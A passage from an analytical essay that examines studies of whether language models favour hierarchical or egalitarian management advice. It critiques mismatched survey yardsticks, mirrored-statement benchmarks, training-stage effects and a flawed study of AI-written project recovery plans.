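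The scoring adds to the uncertainty. The judges received the user's country and the model's answer, but not the dilemma, so they had to infer from the answer how risky it was to object. The main score also measured individualism, which isn't the opposite of deference. An employee who rallies the whole team to oppose the manager is acting collectively but not deferentially. The judges scored authority separately, but their instructions defined the ends of the scale only as collectivist and individualist, so it isn't clear which end meant deference. Jeripity Venkata discarded Llama's authority scores because they hardly varied. The two judges' main scores correlated at 0.575, which is respectable but leaves plenty of room for disagreement about single answers.

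### The yardstick for the manager question

The gap can be negative because the advice scored low or because the reference score was high. The audit includes a table of reference scores, so readers can work out which happened here.

Nine of the countries each contributed nine answers to the "challenge manager" dilemma (three models, each with three versions of the prompt), and the United States contributed three. Weighted by those numbers, the yardsticks average 3.37, so the advice itself must have scored about 3.37 − 0.26 = 3.11. The judges' instructions define 3 as balanced, so the advice was very slightly individualist on average and looked deferential only in comparison with the yardstick.

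The yardstick, however, measured confidence in the government. It came from question Q71 of the World Values Survey (2024), a large international survey, and answers run from 1, "a great deal", to 4, "none at all". Jeripity Venkata labels the question "authority", so distrust of the government counts as individualism. Mexico gets the maximum score of 5.00 and China the minimum of 1.00. If a model gave a Mexican and a Chinese employee the same perfectly balanced advice, it would appear two points too deferential for the Mexican and two points too individualist for the Chinese employee, entirely because people in the two countries differ in how much they trust their government.

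The survey does have a question about authority, but the audit uses it for the marriage dilemmas. Jeripity Venkata labels this question, Q45, "divorce", but in the World Values Survey (2023) it asks about greater respect for authority as a possible future change. VoxDash's *Future*, a page of worldwide results for Q45, lists the answers as good, don't mind and bad, so a higher score means less desire for authority. Against the Q45 yardsticks, which average 2.43 with the same weights, the manager advice has a gap of about +0.68 instead of −0.26, which would make the models less deferential than local values.

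This doesn't establish the opposite conclusion, because someone can want more respect for teachers and the police without wanting employees to keep quiet in meetings. But the sign of the result depends on which survey question is used, and Q45 is at least about authority.

The conversion to a 1–5 scale also has a fault. Jeripity Venkata's formula converts the lowest possible survey answer to 1 and the highest to 5, so China's 1.00 would mean that every Chinese respondent had a great deal of confidence in the government, and Mexico's 5.00 would mean that every Mexican respondent had none. The American figures don't fit the formula either. Excluding people who gave no answer or didn't know, the published counts for Q71 give an average of 2.92 on the survey's four-point scale, which converts to 3.56, but the audit's table lists 4.10.

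The most likely explanation is that the conversion stretched the country averages so that countries near the extremes ended up at 1 or 5. The converted scores would then measure where a country stands relative to others, whereas the judges scored the advice on a scale with a fixed midpoint. This would make the difference between the two scores hard to interpret.

One comparison is still valid despite these problems. The dilemmas about questioning a doctor and about defying one's parents over a degree use the same Q71 yardstick as the manager dilemma, so its faults cancel out when we compare them with that dilemma. The doctor and parent dilemmas both had positive gaps, so the models gave more individualist advice about doctors and parents than about managers, by at least a quarter of a point. Models may treat workplaces differently, but the result may also reflect the prompts. Only the employee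 faces serious career damage for objecting openly, while the patient's family merely thinks that questioning a doctor is inappropriate.

### What the yardsticks do to the headline result

The problem extends beyond the manager dilemma, because four of the audit's five measures come from survey questions that don't match their labels. The fifth, Q6, is about religion, as Jeripity Venkata says. Q75, labelled as a measure of attitudes to gender, is about confidence in universities in the German data of the World Values Survey (2023). In the US data of the World Values Survey (2024), Q31, labelled "obedience", is a statement that men make better business executives than women.

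| Question | Label in the audit | What it asks about | Dilemmas it applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Career against parents' wishes, challenging a manager, questioning a doctor |
| Q75 | Gender | Confidence in universities | A woman's career after marriage |
| Q45 | Divorce | Greater respect for authority | Arranged marriage, unhappy marriage |
| Q31 | Obedience | Men as better business executives | Eldest child moving abroad, reporting a relative |

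Jeripity Venkata checked the match between dilemmas and yardsticks by having GPT-4o sort the ten dilemmas into the same five categories. Its choices agreed reasonably well with the author's (a kappa of 0.62). This check can show whether authority is a sensible topic for a dilemma about a manager, but it evidently didn't reveal that Q71 is about something else.

The largest gap in the audit, +1.85, is for the dilemma about a woman whose husband wants her to give up her career. The benchmark for this dilemma is a survey question about confidence in universities, which the audit's scale counts as collectivist. Countries such as Germany, where three-quarters of respondents had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in universities, therefore get a low benchmark, and advice to keep one's career looks like a departure from local values. The two marriage dilemmas have the next largest gaps, +1.78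 and +1.44, and their benchmark is the question about respect for authority. Without these three dilemmas, the average gap falls from +0.76 to about +0.36, and most of the remaining dilemmas also have mislabelled benchmarks.

The headline figure therefore can't support the claim that models are more individualist than the people they advise. The audit better supports a weaker claim, that two AI judges found the advice on these mostly private dilemmas fairly individualist. Adding the yardsticks back in gives the advice itself an average score of about 3.8, well above the balanced midpoint of 3. The audit didn't ask Nigerians or Brazilians about these dilemmas, so it can't show whether they would find the advice too individualist.

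The Japan result is even less reliable. Japan was the only country with a negative average gap (−0.43), which Jeripity Venkata takes as a sign that the models hold an outdated picture of Japan as hierarchical and group-minded. But Japan's benchmark score is 5.00, the maximum, for four of the ten dilemmas. The advice can't score above 5, so the gap on those four could only be zero or negative, whatever the models wrote. Two of the four are the marriage dilemmas, where Japan's 5.00 means that its people were especially unenthusiastic about greater respect for authority, though Jeripity Venkata reads it as acceptance of divorce.

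Nigeria had the largest positive gap, +1.85, which was 2.28 points above Japan's. But the models treated the two groups almost alike. Adding each country's average yardstick back to its gap gives about 3.9 for the advice to Nigerians and 3.7 for the advice to Japanese users. About nine-tenths of the difference between the gaps therefore comes from the yardsticks.

Jeripity Venkata recalculated the Japan result without the three dilemmas about marriage and women's careers, and the gap became slightly more negative (−0.48). Those dilemmas therefore can't be the only cause, but the recalculation still includes two others with a yardstick of 5.00. These numbers aren't good evidence that the models have an old-fashioned picture of Japanese offices, though the models may well have one.

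All of these recalculations assume that Jeripity Venkata used the yardsticks in the published table. The audit is inconsistent in at least one place, where a worked example gives India's Q75 yardstick as 2.08 but the table has 1.00, so the exact averages may be somewhat off. Correcting them would not make it valid to compare advice about a manager with opinions about a government.

### Remote work, short weeks and long hours

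Some tests cover working conditions, on which an old-fashioned boss and a modern one might also differ. In *BiasLab*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked ten models from American, Chinese and European developers how far they agreed with statements about work, in 12 languages. Each statement was paired with its reverse, so a model judged both "Remote Work is more productive than Office Work" and "Office Work is more productive than Remote Work". Answers ranged from +2 for strong agreement to −2 for strong disagreement. The researchers flipped the sign for the reversed statement, so a model that agreed equally with both would score zero.

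All ten models favoured remote work, with scores from 0.34 for GLM-4.7 Flash, which gave noncommittal answers more than half the time, to 0.94 for GPT-5.2. All ten also favoured the view that a four-day week is better for organisations than a five-day one, with scores from a barely detectable 0.11 for MiMo V2 Flash to 0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4. The direction was the same in every language, so these preferences are not limited to English prompts.

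The mirrored statements reveal differences that a single statement would hide. GPT-5.2 agreed that remote work is more productive and disagreed that office work is. Claude Sonnet 4 firmly rejected the claim for office work but only weakly accepted the claim for remote work. Llama 4 Maverick agreed that a five-day week is better for organisations, but agreed more strongly that a four-day week is. A study using only the five-day statement would have reported that Llama prefers five days.

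*BiasLab* also includes a question about who should lead. Guey and colleagues report that all ten models favoured female managers over male ones. Under their own scoring rule, though, nine of the ten disagreed both with the statement that men are more effective managers and with the statement that women are, but disagreed more strongly with the first. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, averaged −1.82 on the statement favouring men and, after undoing the paper's sign reversal, −0.89 on the one favouring women. This asymmetry is real, but it doesn't show that the models would recommend appointing a woman.

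These preferences are consistent with models favouring fashionable ideas about work, as they did in the *Harvard Business Review* experiment, but they have little to do with hierarchy. A firm can let everyone work from home and still track their keystrokes, and it can adopt a four-day week without changing who approves the budget. The remote-work statement is also a claim about productivity. A model could agree that people get more done at home and still advise a particular manager to bring a struggling team into the office for a week.

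Liu, Samir and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?*, studied social norms less directly, using film plots rather than workplace material. They took 80 plots from English Wikipedia, 20 each from China, India, Iran and the United States, and had both people and GPT-4o write short rules of behaviour suggested by the stories. They then asked GPT-4o how accurate a sample of the rules was, first without mentioning culture and then asking it to answer as someone from each of the four countries.

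GPT-4o's default ratings were closest to those it gave as an American. On a measure where 0 means identical, their average divergence from the ratings it gave as each nationality was 0.12 for the United States, 0.20 for Iran, 0.24 for India and 0.33 for China. Because the comparison is with GPT-4o's own impressions of the four nationalities, it shows that the model's default view resembles its idea of an American's view, which may differ from the views of actual Americans. The claim that models have American values is often based on this sort of result.

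The rule in the title, that it is bad to work all the time, illustrates the difference. GPT-4o strongly agreed with it by default, but when it answered as a Chinese person, its most likely answer was to disagree. Chinese annotators moderately agreed, so on this rule the default answer was closer to theirs than the answer GPT-4o gave as a Chinese person. Liu and colleagues connect that answer with a stereotype of Chinese people as happy to overwork, and point out that many younger people in China have been pushing back against the "996" schedule of 9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week.

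The researchers added this single rule by hand because its opposite is a familiar stereotype, so it can't show how GPT-4o treats working hours in general. It does point to a default in the same direction as the one in *BiasLab*. The models' default answers in these studies don't read like those of a boss who expects everyone to work until nine in the evening.

### What holds for each sense of "hierarchical"

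The claim that models assume hierarchy is weakest on centralisation. When they had to choose, models from different developers leaned towards giving autonomy to the outlying parts of a company. The strength of this lean is uncertain because percentages are missing and the order of the options had an effect, but nothing here suggests a lean towards centralisation. The extra levels in the team structures that a model designed don't show where decisions are taken.

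The evidence on deference also points away from the popular claim, though less firmly. The low power distance scores in CDEval and in the free-text part of *LLM-GLOBE* agree with the preference for Nordic answers in CCD-Bench, but models wrote the answer options in CDEval and CCD-Bench and scored the answers in *LLM-GLOBE*. The manager dilemma doesn't contradict these results, since its answers averaged close to balanced for an office where the user had warned that open objection was dangerous. The most plausible reading is that models encourage employees to raise problems, but politely and often in private. This advice may seem timid to someone who expects blunt disagreement in meetings and reckless to someone whose colleagues never question a superior.

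None of these experiments tested whether models favour giving work a single accountable owner. Individualism scores are weak evidence of this, because they come mostly from questions about personal freedom, family and community. We can't infer from a model's advice to marry whom you like that it would make one person answerable for a late project. Single owners don't require centralised authority, as GitLab's rules show, so a model could strongly favour them and still look egalitarian in every test described here.

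Whether models favour heavy formal procedure is equally uncertain. The Nordic preference is compatible with favouring rules, since Nordic societies rely on them so much, but o3's one-sentence answers are too short to contain a change log or an approval process. GPT-4's uncertainty avoidance score in CDEval doesn't settle the question either, because Hofstede's version of that dimension isn't about following rules. A model can advise an executive to trust the teams, then give one of those teams a six-page recovery plan with a sign-off at the end of each phase. Detecting this would require examining the plan itself.

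## Where the defaults come from

Developers rarely publish the text they train models on, so it is hard to trace a default to its source. Researchers instead compare a model before and after a stage of training, or compare models trained on different material. Most of these comparisons cover politics and general values, and few are about work.

### English text and its tone

If most of the text used in pre-training, the first stage of training, is English, and people who write about management in English tend to share certain views, the model will tend to reproduce those views. Meta's 2023 paper on Llama 2 put the English share of its pre-training text at 89.7%. The example conversations that turn a model into an assistant can be just as heavily English. Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, ran language detection on two collections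 of them and found that one was 87% English and the other 99.9%.

A language's share of the training text is a poor guide to the values in a model's answers. Swedish, Finnish and Danish together made up about 0.2% of Llama 2's pre-training text, yet every model that Rahman and Salam tested chose the Nordic answers most often. Those answers were written in English, and many people who write in English recommend the kind of consensual workplace that the answers described.

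Masoud and colleagues compared two chat models built on Llama 2, one tuned for English and the other for Chinese. They asked each model to play an American, a Chinese person and an Arab, and to rate how proud it was of its nationality in each role. The Chinese-tuned model answered "very proud" every time. The English-tuned one answered "not very proud" as an American and gave no answer for the other two. The tuning language therefore changes the answers, but it doesn't simply give the model that country's outlook. For example, when asked how often it was happy, the Chinese-tuned model answered "never" as a Chinese person.

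Another finding by Masoud and colleagues seems to count against the English explanation. They asked GPT-4, which was trained mostly on English, to answer as a person from each of the three places. Its answers ranked China correctly on four of Hofstede's six dimensions and the United States on none. However, this is weak evidence, because random rankings would place China correctly on at least four dimensions about one time in ten.

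A more specific explanation is the tone of business writing, which Romasanta and colleagues use to explain "trendslop". *Meet ‘trendslop,’ the new, AI-fueled scourge of workplace consultants everywhere* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports their view that models pick up the good or bad connotations of words from training text. "Augmentation" sounds progressive and "commoditization" outdated, so a model recommends the first and avoids the second. The same could easily be true of "hierarchy", which business writers often pair with "rigid", and "collaboration", which they seldom criticise.

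Rogelberg reports that the models often kept their preference when the researchers reworded the prompts. Rewording should weaken a preference that depends only on individual words, so this suggests that the preference depends on the idea as well as the wording.

A model might also recommend something because people write about it a lot, whether or not they praise it. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models recommend AI-related options disproportionately often when people ask for advice. It also compares how open models internally represent generic prompts about academic fields and the names of particular fields. "Artificial Intelligence" was the closest match whether the prompt was positive, negative or neutral, so a favourable tone can't be the whole explanation. A large number of articles about self-managing teams could likewise make a model more likely to recommend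 them, even if half the articles were critical.

A direct test would be to train two small models on two sets of business texts that differ only in how favourably they describe hierarchy, then compare their advice. Nobody seems to have published one.

### The management canon

Training text almost certainly includes many plans, templates, course notes and exam guides based on a few published standards. Each standard contains assumptions about authority, and a model that faithfully follows the standard reproduces them. Three of the best-known standards would prescribe quite different ways of handling the late project.

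| Standard | Where it was written | Who has authority | What happens to a late project |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRINCE2 | Britain, by a government computing agency | A project board, led by an executive | The project manager reports to the board if the delay exceeds an agreed limit |
| PMBOK Guide (2017 edition) | United States, by the Project Management Institute | A sponsor, who authorises the project manager | A change to the approved schedule goes through formal change control |
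| Agile Manifesto | United States, by 17 software developers at a ski resort in Utah | Mostly the team, working daily with business people | The team and the business people adjust the work |

PRINCE2 comes closest to the plan with the steering committee. Its board has an executive, someone who represents the users and someone who represents the suppliers. The executive answers for the project and has the last word, so the board doesn't decide by majority vote. The board also sets limits, called tolerances, on things such as time and cost. When a forecast exceeds one, the project manager must send the board an exception report, and the board may ask for a new plan.

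Yet PRINCE2 also delegates a good deal. If the board has allowed three weeks of slippage, a project manager who is two weeks late can deal with it without asking for approval. The method assumes one accountable owner and plenty of formal procedure, but not that every decision belongs at the top. Organisations are also expected to tailor it to the project, which a model can't do sensibly if the prompt contains no information about the organisation.

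In the 2017 PMBOK Guide, the sponsor issues a charter that gives the project manager authority to use the organisation's people and money. The guide also recommends a responsibility chart with only one accountable person for each task. The 2021 edition is organised around twelve principles instead of processes, and describes both centralised and distributed ways of leading a team. A model that follows the PMBOK Guide could therefore produce either a strict plan or a fairly relaxed one, depending on which edition influenced its training text more.

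The Agile Manifesto (2001) values "individuals and interactions over processes and tools", and one of its principles is that the best designs come from self-organising teams. It mentions no sponsor, board or escalation route. Another principle is that the team regularly discusses how to become more effective, which assumes that people will criticise how things are going in front of their colleagues. Scrum, the best-known agile method, still has a product owner who decides the order of the team's work, and the 2020 *Scrum Guide* specifies that this is "one person, not a committee".

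All three standards come from Britain or the United States, so "Anglo-American management" doesn't describe a single attitude to authority. A model could learn about both the board and the self-organising team from British and American text alone.

The evidence that the canon causes these defaults is still circumstantial, because none of the experiments described here traces a model's plans back to a standard. Distinctive vocabulary would be useful evidence, such as an "exception report" in a plan for a client who never mentioned PRINCE2. A test in a country with its own standard would also help. German federal IT projects use V-Modell XT. If models gave German ministries plans in the style of PRINCE2, that would be strong evidence of the British standard's influence. If they used V-Modell XT there and something else elsewhere, the canon would still matter, but its country of origin would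 matter less.

### What tuning changes

Preference tuning could change a model's defaults if the judges consistently favoured, for example, egalitarian answers. Ryan and colleagues looked for such shifts in nine open models. Two were base models, which have only had pre-training, and seven were tuned versions of them. The researchers compared the models' answers to 245 survey questions with those of people in seven countries. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more Llama 2 agreed with Americans than with people in three other countries.

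| Compared with | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 | 4.5 |
| China | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Nigeria | −2.5 | 3.5 |

The other models moved in the same direction. The shifts are small, and agreement with Germany and Australia didn't change significantly relative to the United States. Before tuning, Llama 2 agreed slightly more with Nigerians than with Americans, which is hard to explain if the bias comes from English text alone. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar result by David Rozado, who found that most chat models leaned left on political tests while their base models were comparatively neutral. However, base models aren't trained to answer questions, so some of this neutrality may be noise.

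Supervised fine-tuning, the training on example answers that comes before preference tuning, could also have caused the shifts, so these results don't show that the judges were responsible. Ryan and colleagues couldn't separate the effects of the two steps in Llama 2 because Meta never released the intermediate version.

For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned four base models and tested them during training with 550 questions on topics such as immigration and abortion. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly, and the direction depended on the training examples. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, 72% of the relevant examples were neutral. One Llama model trained on it became much more neutral about immigration, mostly within the first tenth of the training. In Alpaca, a set of machine-written examples, 67% took a supportive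 stance, and the same Llama model became more supportive when trained on Alpaca instead.

Preference tuning on two standard datasets then changed the models' stances very little. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly differed in length, tone or style and seldom in values. When they created pairs with opposite stances, the tuning method DPO changed the models' stances considerably, but another method, PPO, still had almost no effect.

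This makes it doubtful that human judges are the main reason models give egalitarian answers. The example answers seem a likelier source, and developers often get those from other models. WildChat's answers, for instance, came from OpenAI's chatbots. This could help explain why models from different companies lean the same way. Developers' own choices presumably matter too, since Rahman and Salam found that models from the same developer resemble each other more than models from the same country do.

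#### How a small majority can become a rule

In theory, preference tuning can still have a very large effect. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) gives a formal argument that it greatly over-represents the majority view. Suppose 60% of judges prefer the recovery plan with a team meeting and 40% prefer the one with a steering committee. Training first turns these choices into scores, and then makes the higher-scoring plan more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. At the theoretical optimum, the odds of the team-meeting plan are:

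new odds = old odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

Here p is the share of judges who prefer that plan, and β is the strength of the penalty, usually between 0.01 and 0.1. Suppose 60% of judges prefer the team meeting, the model originally chose each plan half the time, and β is 0.1. The new odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so the model would recommend the team meeting 98% of the time. Even with a 55% majority, it would do so 88% of the time.

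Real training often stops well short of this optimum, and it can only amplify differences that the judges see. If the two answers differ mainly in length and polish, tuning will mostly amplify those. Ryan and colleagues cite earlier research which found that preference tuning made answers longer and more assertive.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained three models towards one end of each of Hofstede's dimensions, using questions from CDEval but leaving out every question about work and family. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose the trained side on nearly all the test questions. The effect was about as strong on questions about work and family as on the other topics. A developer could therefore make a model more or less egalitarian about work without training it on any examples about work. The training was deliberately one-sided,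 so the results are not evidence of how the companies tuned their own models.

#### Fewer different answers

Tuning also makes a model's answers more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) followed Olmo 3, whose developer publishes a version from each training stage. They collected 16 answers to each prompt and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. One line of the model, Think, lost 62% of the base model's variety in supervised fine-tuning and 4% in preference tuning. The other, Instruct, lost 38% and 23%. Both finished with slightly more than a third of the original variety.

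The researchers link Think's early loss of variety to its examples, which came from just two other models. Think's answers to questions on contested topics lost 78% of their variety, although some still contradicted each other.

Training a model on examples from many cultures doesn't necessarily make its answers vary more between cultures. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, tuned six models on survey answers from people in up to 14 countries. On a measure of how much answers differ between cultures, people scored 37.9, while the models scored between 17.5 and 31.2 before tuning and below 11 afterwards. The models' answers became closer to the respondents' on average, largely because the models gave the most common answer more often than people do.

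Narrowing helps explain why a model keeps giving the same sort of advice, but it doesn't determine what that advice is. A model that recommends decentralisation nine times in ten may have learned from examples that favoured it only six times in ten.

### Stereotypes of named countries

If a prompt mentions Japan, a model may draw on what English-language writers have said about Japanese offices, including clichés about silent subordinates. This could explain why naming a country sometimes makes the answer worse. For example, when GPT-4o played a Chinese person, it was more tolerant of constant work than the Chinese annotators were. The same mechanism can't explain what a model recommends when no country is mentioned.

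A country's name can affect a model's judgement. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias* reports that models rated identical texts differently depending on the stated author, with a strong bias against Chinese authors. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias* adds that the study covered 192,000 assessments by four models, one of them from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The texts were about subjects such as vaccination and geopolitics, so the results don't show how the models portray Chinese workplaces.

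Ryan and colleagues found a clue to where chatbots' opinions of countries come from. They tested the reward model that scored the chatbot Starling's answers during preference tuning. They took 554 questions from Reddit, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score 181 countries as possible answers. Its ranking closely matched Americans' opinions of foreign countries in a 2017 Gallup poll (correlation 0.93).

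Starling itself didn't adopt this ranking. The opinions of countries it expressed stayed close to the base model's, so they probably came from pre-training. This fits the stereotype explanation, though an opinion of a country is very different from a view on who may contradict a manager.

There is also evidence that models' views of national cultures are not purely stereotypes. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared how models represent 43 countries internally with how people there answered the World Values Survey. Countries that a model represented as similar tended to have people with similar values, and the match was at least as good as the one between values and geographical distance, a correlation of 0.25. That is modest, but models evidently have some accurate information. They could still exaggerate real differences, as many stereotypes do.

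The defaults may not come only from English text. The AI testing company Giskard had models write stories in several languages and found that harmful stereotypes changed with the language of the prompt, often targeting locally prominent groups. If the stereotypes came only from English text, they should have stayed much the same in every language.

### One model, two kinds of advice

The canon and the tone of business writing could together lead a model to recommend decentralisation when asked about strategy, but write plans full of named owners and escalation steps. This is an inference that no study found so far has tested directly.

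A question about whether to centralise resembles the opening of a business magazine article, and writers of those articles tend to favour autonomy. A request for a recovery plan resembles the heading of a template, and many templates descend from PRINCE2 or the PMBOK Guide. The model continues each in the usual way, so without needing any overall view about authority, it could praise self-managing teams in one answer and recommend referring a two-week delay to a steering committee in the next. Preference tuning might strengthen the habit, because a judge who likes thorough answers will probably reward a plan with an owner for every task and a section on escalation.

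Any useful plan has to state who does what, so plans might name owners even if PRINCE2 had never existed. Escalation steps are better evidence of the management canon's influence, because a team can recover from a delay without them.

Researchers could test whether the type of document matters most by describing one company and asking the same model for an opinion on who should decide, a formal recovery plan, and an email inviting the team to discuss the delay. If it does, approval steps should appear in the plan and be mostly absent from the email. Single owners should appear more consistently across the answers, because PRINCE2, the PMBOK Guide and Scrum all have them. Approval steps in all three answers would suggest a general preference for hierarchy. Running the same requests on a base model would help show whether that preference came from pre-training or tuning.

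## How the assumptions appear in project and methodology documents

The project plans a model writes should reveal its assumptions about authority better than its survey answers, but few researchers have studied such plans. The closest study is *Cultural Framing in AI-Generated Project Recovery Advice* (Jayasundara, 2026), published in *PM World Journal*, which examines recovery plans for a project that is two weeks late.

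### One late project in five countries

Jayasundara asked each model to act as an expert project management consultant. The user was a project manager whose team, based in a named country, was two weeks behind schedule with a fixed deadline. Each model had to write a detailed, step-by-step action plan and a stakeholder communication strategy. Only the country changed between prompts. GPT-4o (in ChatGPT), DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered three times per country, in a new chat each time, which produced 45 plans.

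Two coders then scored every plan from 1 to 5 on two of Hofstede's dimensions, looking for phrases such as these:

| | Signs of a low score | Signs of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism | Team consensus, shared responsibility, joint committee | Individual accountability, single-point ownership, direct escalation, top-down directives |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexible adaptation, minimal procedural control, rapid prototyping | Formal documentation, detailed risk registers, strict escalation workflows, hourly milestone tracking |

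Jayasundara reports that the coders agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for individualism and 0.79 for uncertainty avoidance. In the results below, each pair of numbers gives the average scores for individualism and uncertainty avoidance, in that order. The last column gives Hofstede's individualism score for the country, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Team's country | ChatGPT | DeepSeek | Gemini | Hofstede |
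|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.8 / 2.4 | 2.5 / 3.3 | 3.8 / 2.9 | 91 |
| Japan | 3.0 / 4.5 | 1.3 / 4.9 | 2.0 / 4.5 | 46 |
| India | 4.5 / 3.0 | 2.3 / 3.5 | 3.5 / 3.0 | 48 |
| Sri Lanka | 3.5 / 3.5 | 1.8 / 4.5 | 2.8 / 4.0 | about 35 |
| United Arab Emirates | 4.0 / 4.0 | 2.0 / 4.8 | 3.0 / 4.2 | 25 |

Jayasundara concludes that ChatGPT is strongly individualistic, DeepSeek collectivist and highly structured, and Gemini moderate and adaptable. If the scores are sound, the model affected individualism more than the country did. ChatGPT's lowest individualism score (3.0, for Japan) is above DeepSeek's highest (2.5, for the United States), so an American manager who used DeepSeek got more collectivist advice than a Japanese manager who used ChatGPT. The country mattered more for uncertainty avoidance, where each model's scores varied by at least 1.6 points between countries, but the models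 differed by at most 1.0 point for the same country.

The paper quotes only two of the 45 plans. In ChatGPT's plan for an American team, the manager personally monitors progress and assigns a single point of contact to each critical activity. DeepSeek's plan for a Japanese team sets up a joint alignment committee, formal risk registers and structured escalation. This contrast exaggerates the difference between the models because the teams' countries also differ. ChatGPT's plans for American teams and DeepSeek's plans for Japanese teams scored 3.5 points apart on individualism, whereas the two models were 2.3 points apart for American teams and 1.7 for Japanese ones.

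### Checking the scores

For most models, the overall average differs from the average of the five country scores. The two should be equal, because every model wrote the same number of plans for each country.

| | Reported average | Average of the five countries |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, individualism | 4.2 | 3.96 |
| ChatGPT, uncertainty avoidance | 3.4 | 3.48 |
| DeepSeek, individualism | 2.1 | 1.98 |
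| DeepSeek, uncertainty avoidance | 4.3 | 4.20 |
| Gemini, individualism | 3.1 | 3.02 |
| Gemini, uncertainty avoidance | 3.7 | 3.72 |

Rounding in the country scores can shift an average by 0.05 at most. That could explain the errors in ChatGPT's figure for uncertainty avoidance and Gemini's for individualism, but not those in ChatGPT's figure for individualism or either of DeepSeek's figures. The errors are small and don't change the order of the models.

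The country scores themselves have a more serious problem. Each should be the average of three whole numbers, so every score in the country table should end in .0, .3 or .7 after rounding, but 18 of the 30 don't. For example, ChatGPT's score for the United States is 4.8, but 5, 5 and 4 average 4.7, and three 5s average 5.0. Fifteen of the 18 would be possible if Jayasundara averaged the two coders' separate scores or let them use half points. However, the paper reports that the coders settled their disagreements by discussion and doesn't mention half points. The other three scores, 2.4, 2.9 and 4.9, are impossible either way.

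It isn't clear who did the coding, either. In the methods section, Jayasundara describes two independent coders who didn't know the study's hypotheses, but writes in a declaration at the end that the author alone did all the coding. If so, it is unclear how the kappas were calculated, since they normally measure agreement between coders.

Jayasundara emphasises the claim that, for India and Sri Lanka, all three models leaned further towards individualism and uncertainty avoidance than Hofstede's profiles would predict. But DeepSeek's individualism scores for these countries were 2.3 and 1.8, both on the collectivist side of the midpoint. A crude conversion of Hofstede's scores to a 1–5 scale gives about 2.9 for India and 2.4 for Sri Lanka, so DeepSeek was less individualist than both profiles. Jayasundara warns that the two scales aren't directly comparable, but without some such comparison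 the claim about South Asia has no basis. The paper includes no Hofstede scores for uncertainty avoidance to compare with the models' scores.

On the same rough scale, the biggest mismatches are outside South Asia. DeepSeek scored 2.5 for the United States, where the converted benchmark is 4.6, the largest gap in the table. ChatGPT scored 4.0 for the United Arab Emirates, where the benchmark is 2.0.

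The scores also don't show that Gemini adapted to the country more than the others. Its individualism scores span 1.8 points, the same as ChatGPT's, and its uncertainty avoidance scores span 1.6 points, compared with ChatGPT's 2.1. Jayasundara mentions that Gemini referred more often to local practices, such as consensus-building in Japan, and the label may reflect that.

The countries came out in the same order on individualism for all three models, from the United States at the top through India, the Emirates and Sri Lanka down to Japan. In Hofstede's scores, Japan is almost level with India and well above the Emirates. The models may share a stereotype of Japanese offices, or the coders may have expected collectivism when they saw the word "Japan". Jayasundara doesn't mention removing country names before the scoring, a step that would have helped to separate these explanations.

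### Why the study can't show whether models assume hierarchy

Even if the arithmetic were correct, these scores would be a poor measure of hierarchy. Jayasundara didn't measure power distance and leaves it for future research. The coding rules also count "top-down directives" as a sign of individualism, so a plan's individualism score rises both when a department head gives orders nobody may question and when an engineer owns a task and decides how to do it. A joint committee lowers the score, even if its members are directors whom nobody contradicts. DeepSeek's "collectivist" plans could therefore be steeply hierarchical, and ChatGPT's "individualistic" ones could be hierarchical or not.

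Some of the structure in the plans came from the request. Almost any writer would produce a structured plan with the manager in charge if a manager who leads the team asked for a detailed, step-by-step plan. Every prompt also named a country, so the study did not measure what the plans look like by default, when no country is named. Testing that would have required only nine more plans.

The models were old by the time of the study, which Jayasundara describes as a snapshot of May 2026. *Civic Education in the Age of AI* (Trust, Maloy and colleagues, 2025) dates GPT-4o to May 2024. A later version, from November 2024, ranked only 127th on the public leaderboard LM Arena when Nguyen, Fu and colleagues (2026) used it in *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*.

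The idea behind the study is still good. Jayasundara used a request a manager might really make and published both the prompt and the coding rules, so anyone can repeat the experiment with current models, add a version of the prompt that names no country, and score centralisation, deference, single owners and formal procedure separately.

### Project plans, processes and teams

Other studies of AI-written project documents mostly assess the documents' quality. *A systematic review of generative AI usage for IT project management* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Barcaui and colleagues compared a project plan from GPT-4 with one from a human project manager. They looked at coherence, completeness and structure. GPT-4 efficiently covered a broad range of planning items in a consistent format, while the human showed better judgement about the particular situation.

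Scoring a project plan for completeness can rely on a hidden assumption about authority. If the checklist includes an approval procedure, a plan for a team that doesn't use approvals loses marks for omitting one. Nobody seems to have scored AI-written project plans or charters (the documents that authorise a project) for who they give authority to when the prompt doesn't specify this.

Azie and Meng (2025), in *The Ethical Compass of the Machine*, tested the advice that ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama gave on 12 ethical dilemmas in construction, such as safety pressures and conflicts of interest. They scored the answers out of 5, and the averages were 4.35 for ChatGPT, 4.21 for Gemini and 3.92 for Llama. They found the advice generic, with few references to British regulations, which suggests that the models weren't adapting it much to local institutions. Their checklist includes a score for relevance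 to the context, but the published results omit it. They also name three models but count 72 answers, which is the right number for two. The published "accountability" score rates the quality of the advice and doesn't record whom the advice would hold accountable.

The 12 industry professionals Azie and Meng interviewed insisted on human oversight of such advice. A manager in *Software Project Management with LLM-Based Automation* (2026) also said the team remained responsible for whatever a model generated. This responsibility is separate from accountability within the plan, so a project manager can be responsible for using a bad plan even if the plan makes the sponsor answerable for delays.

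#### Removing a step from a process

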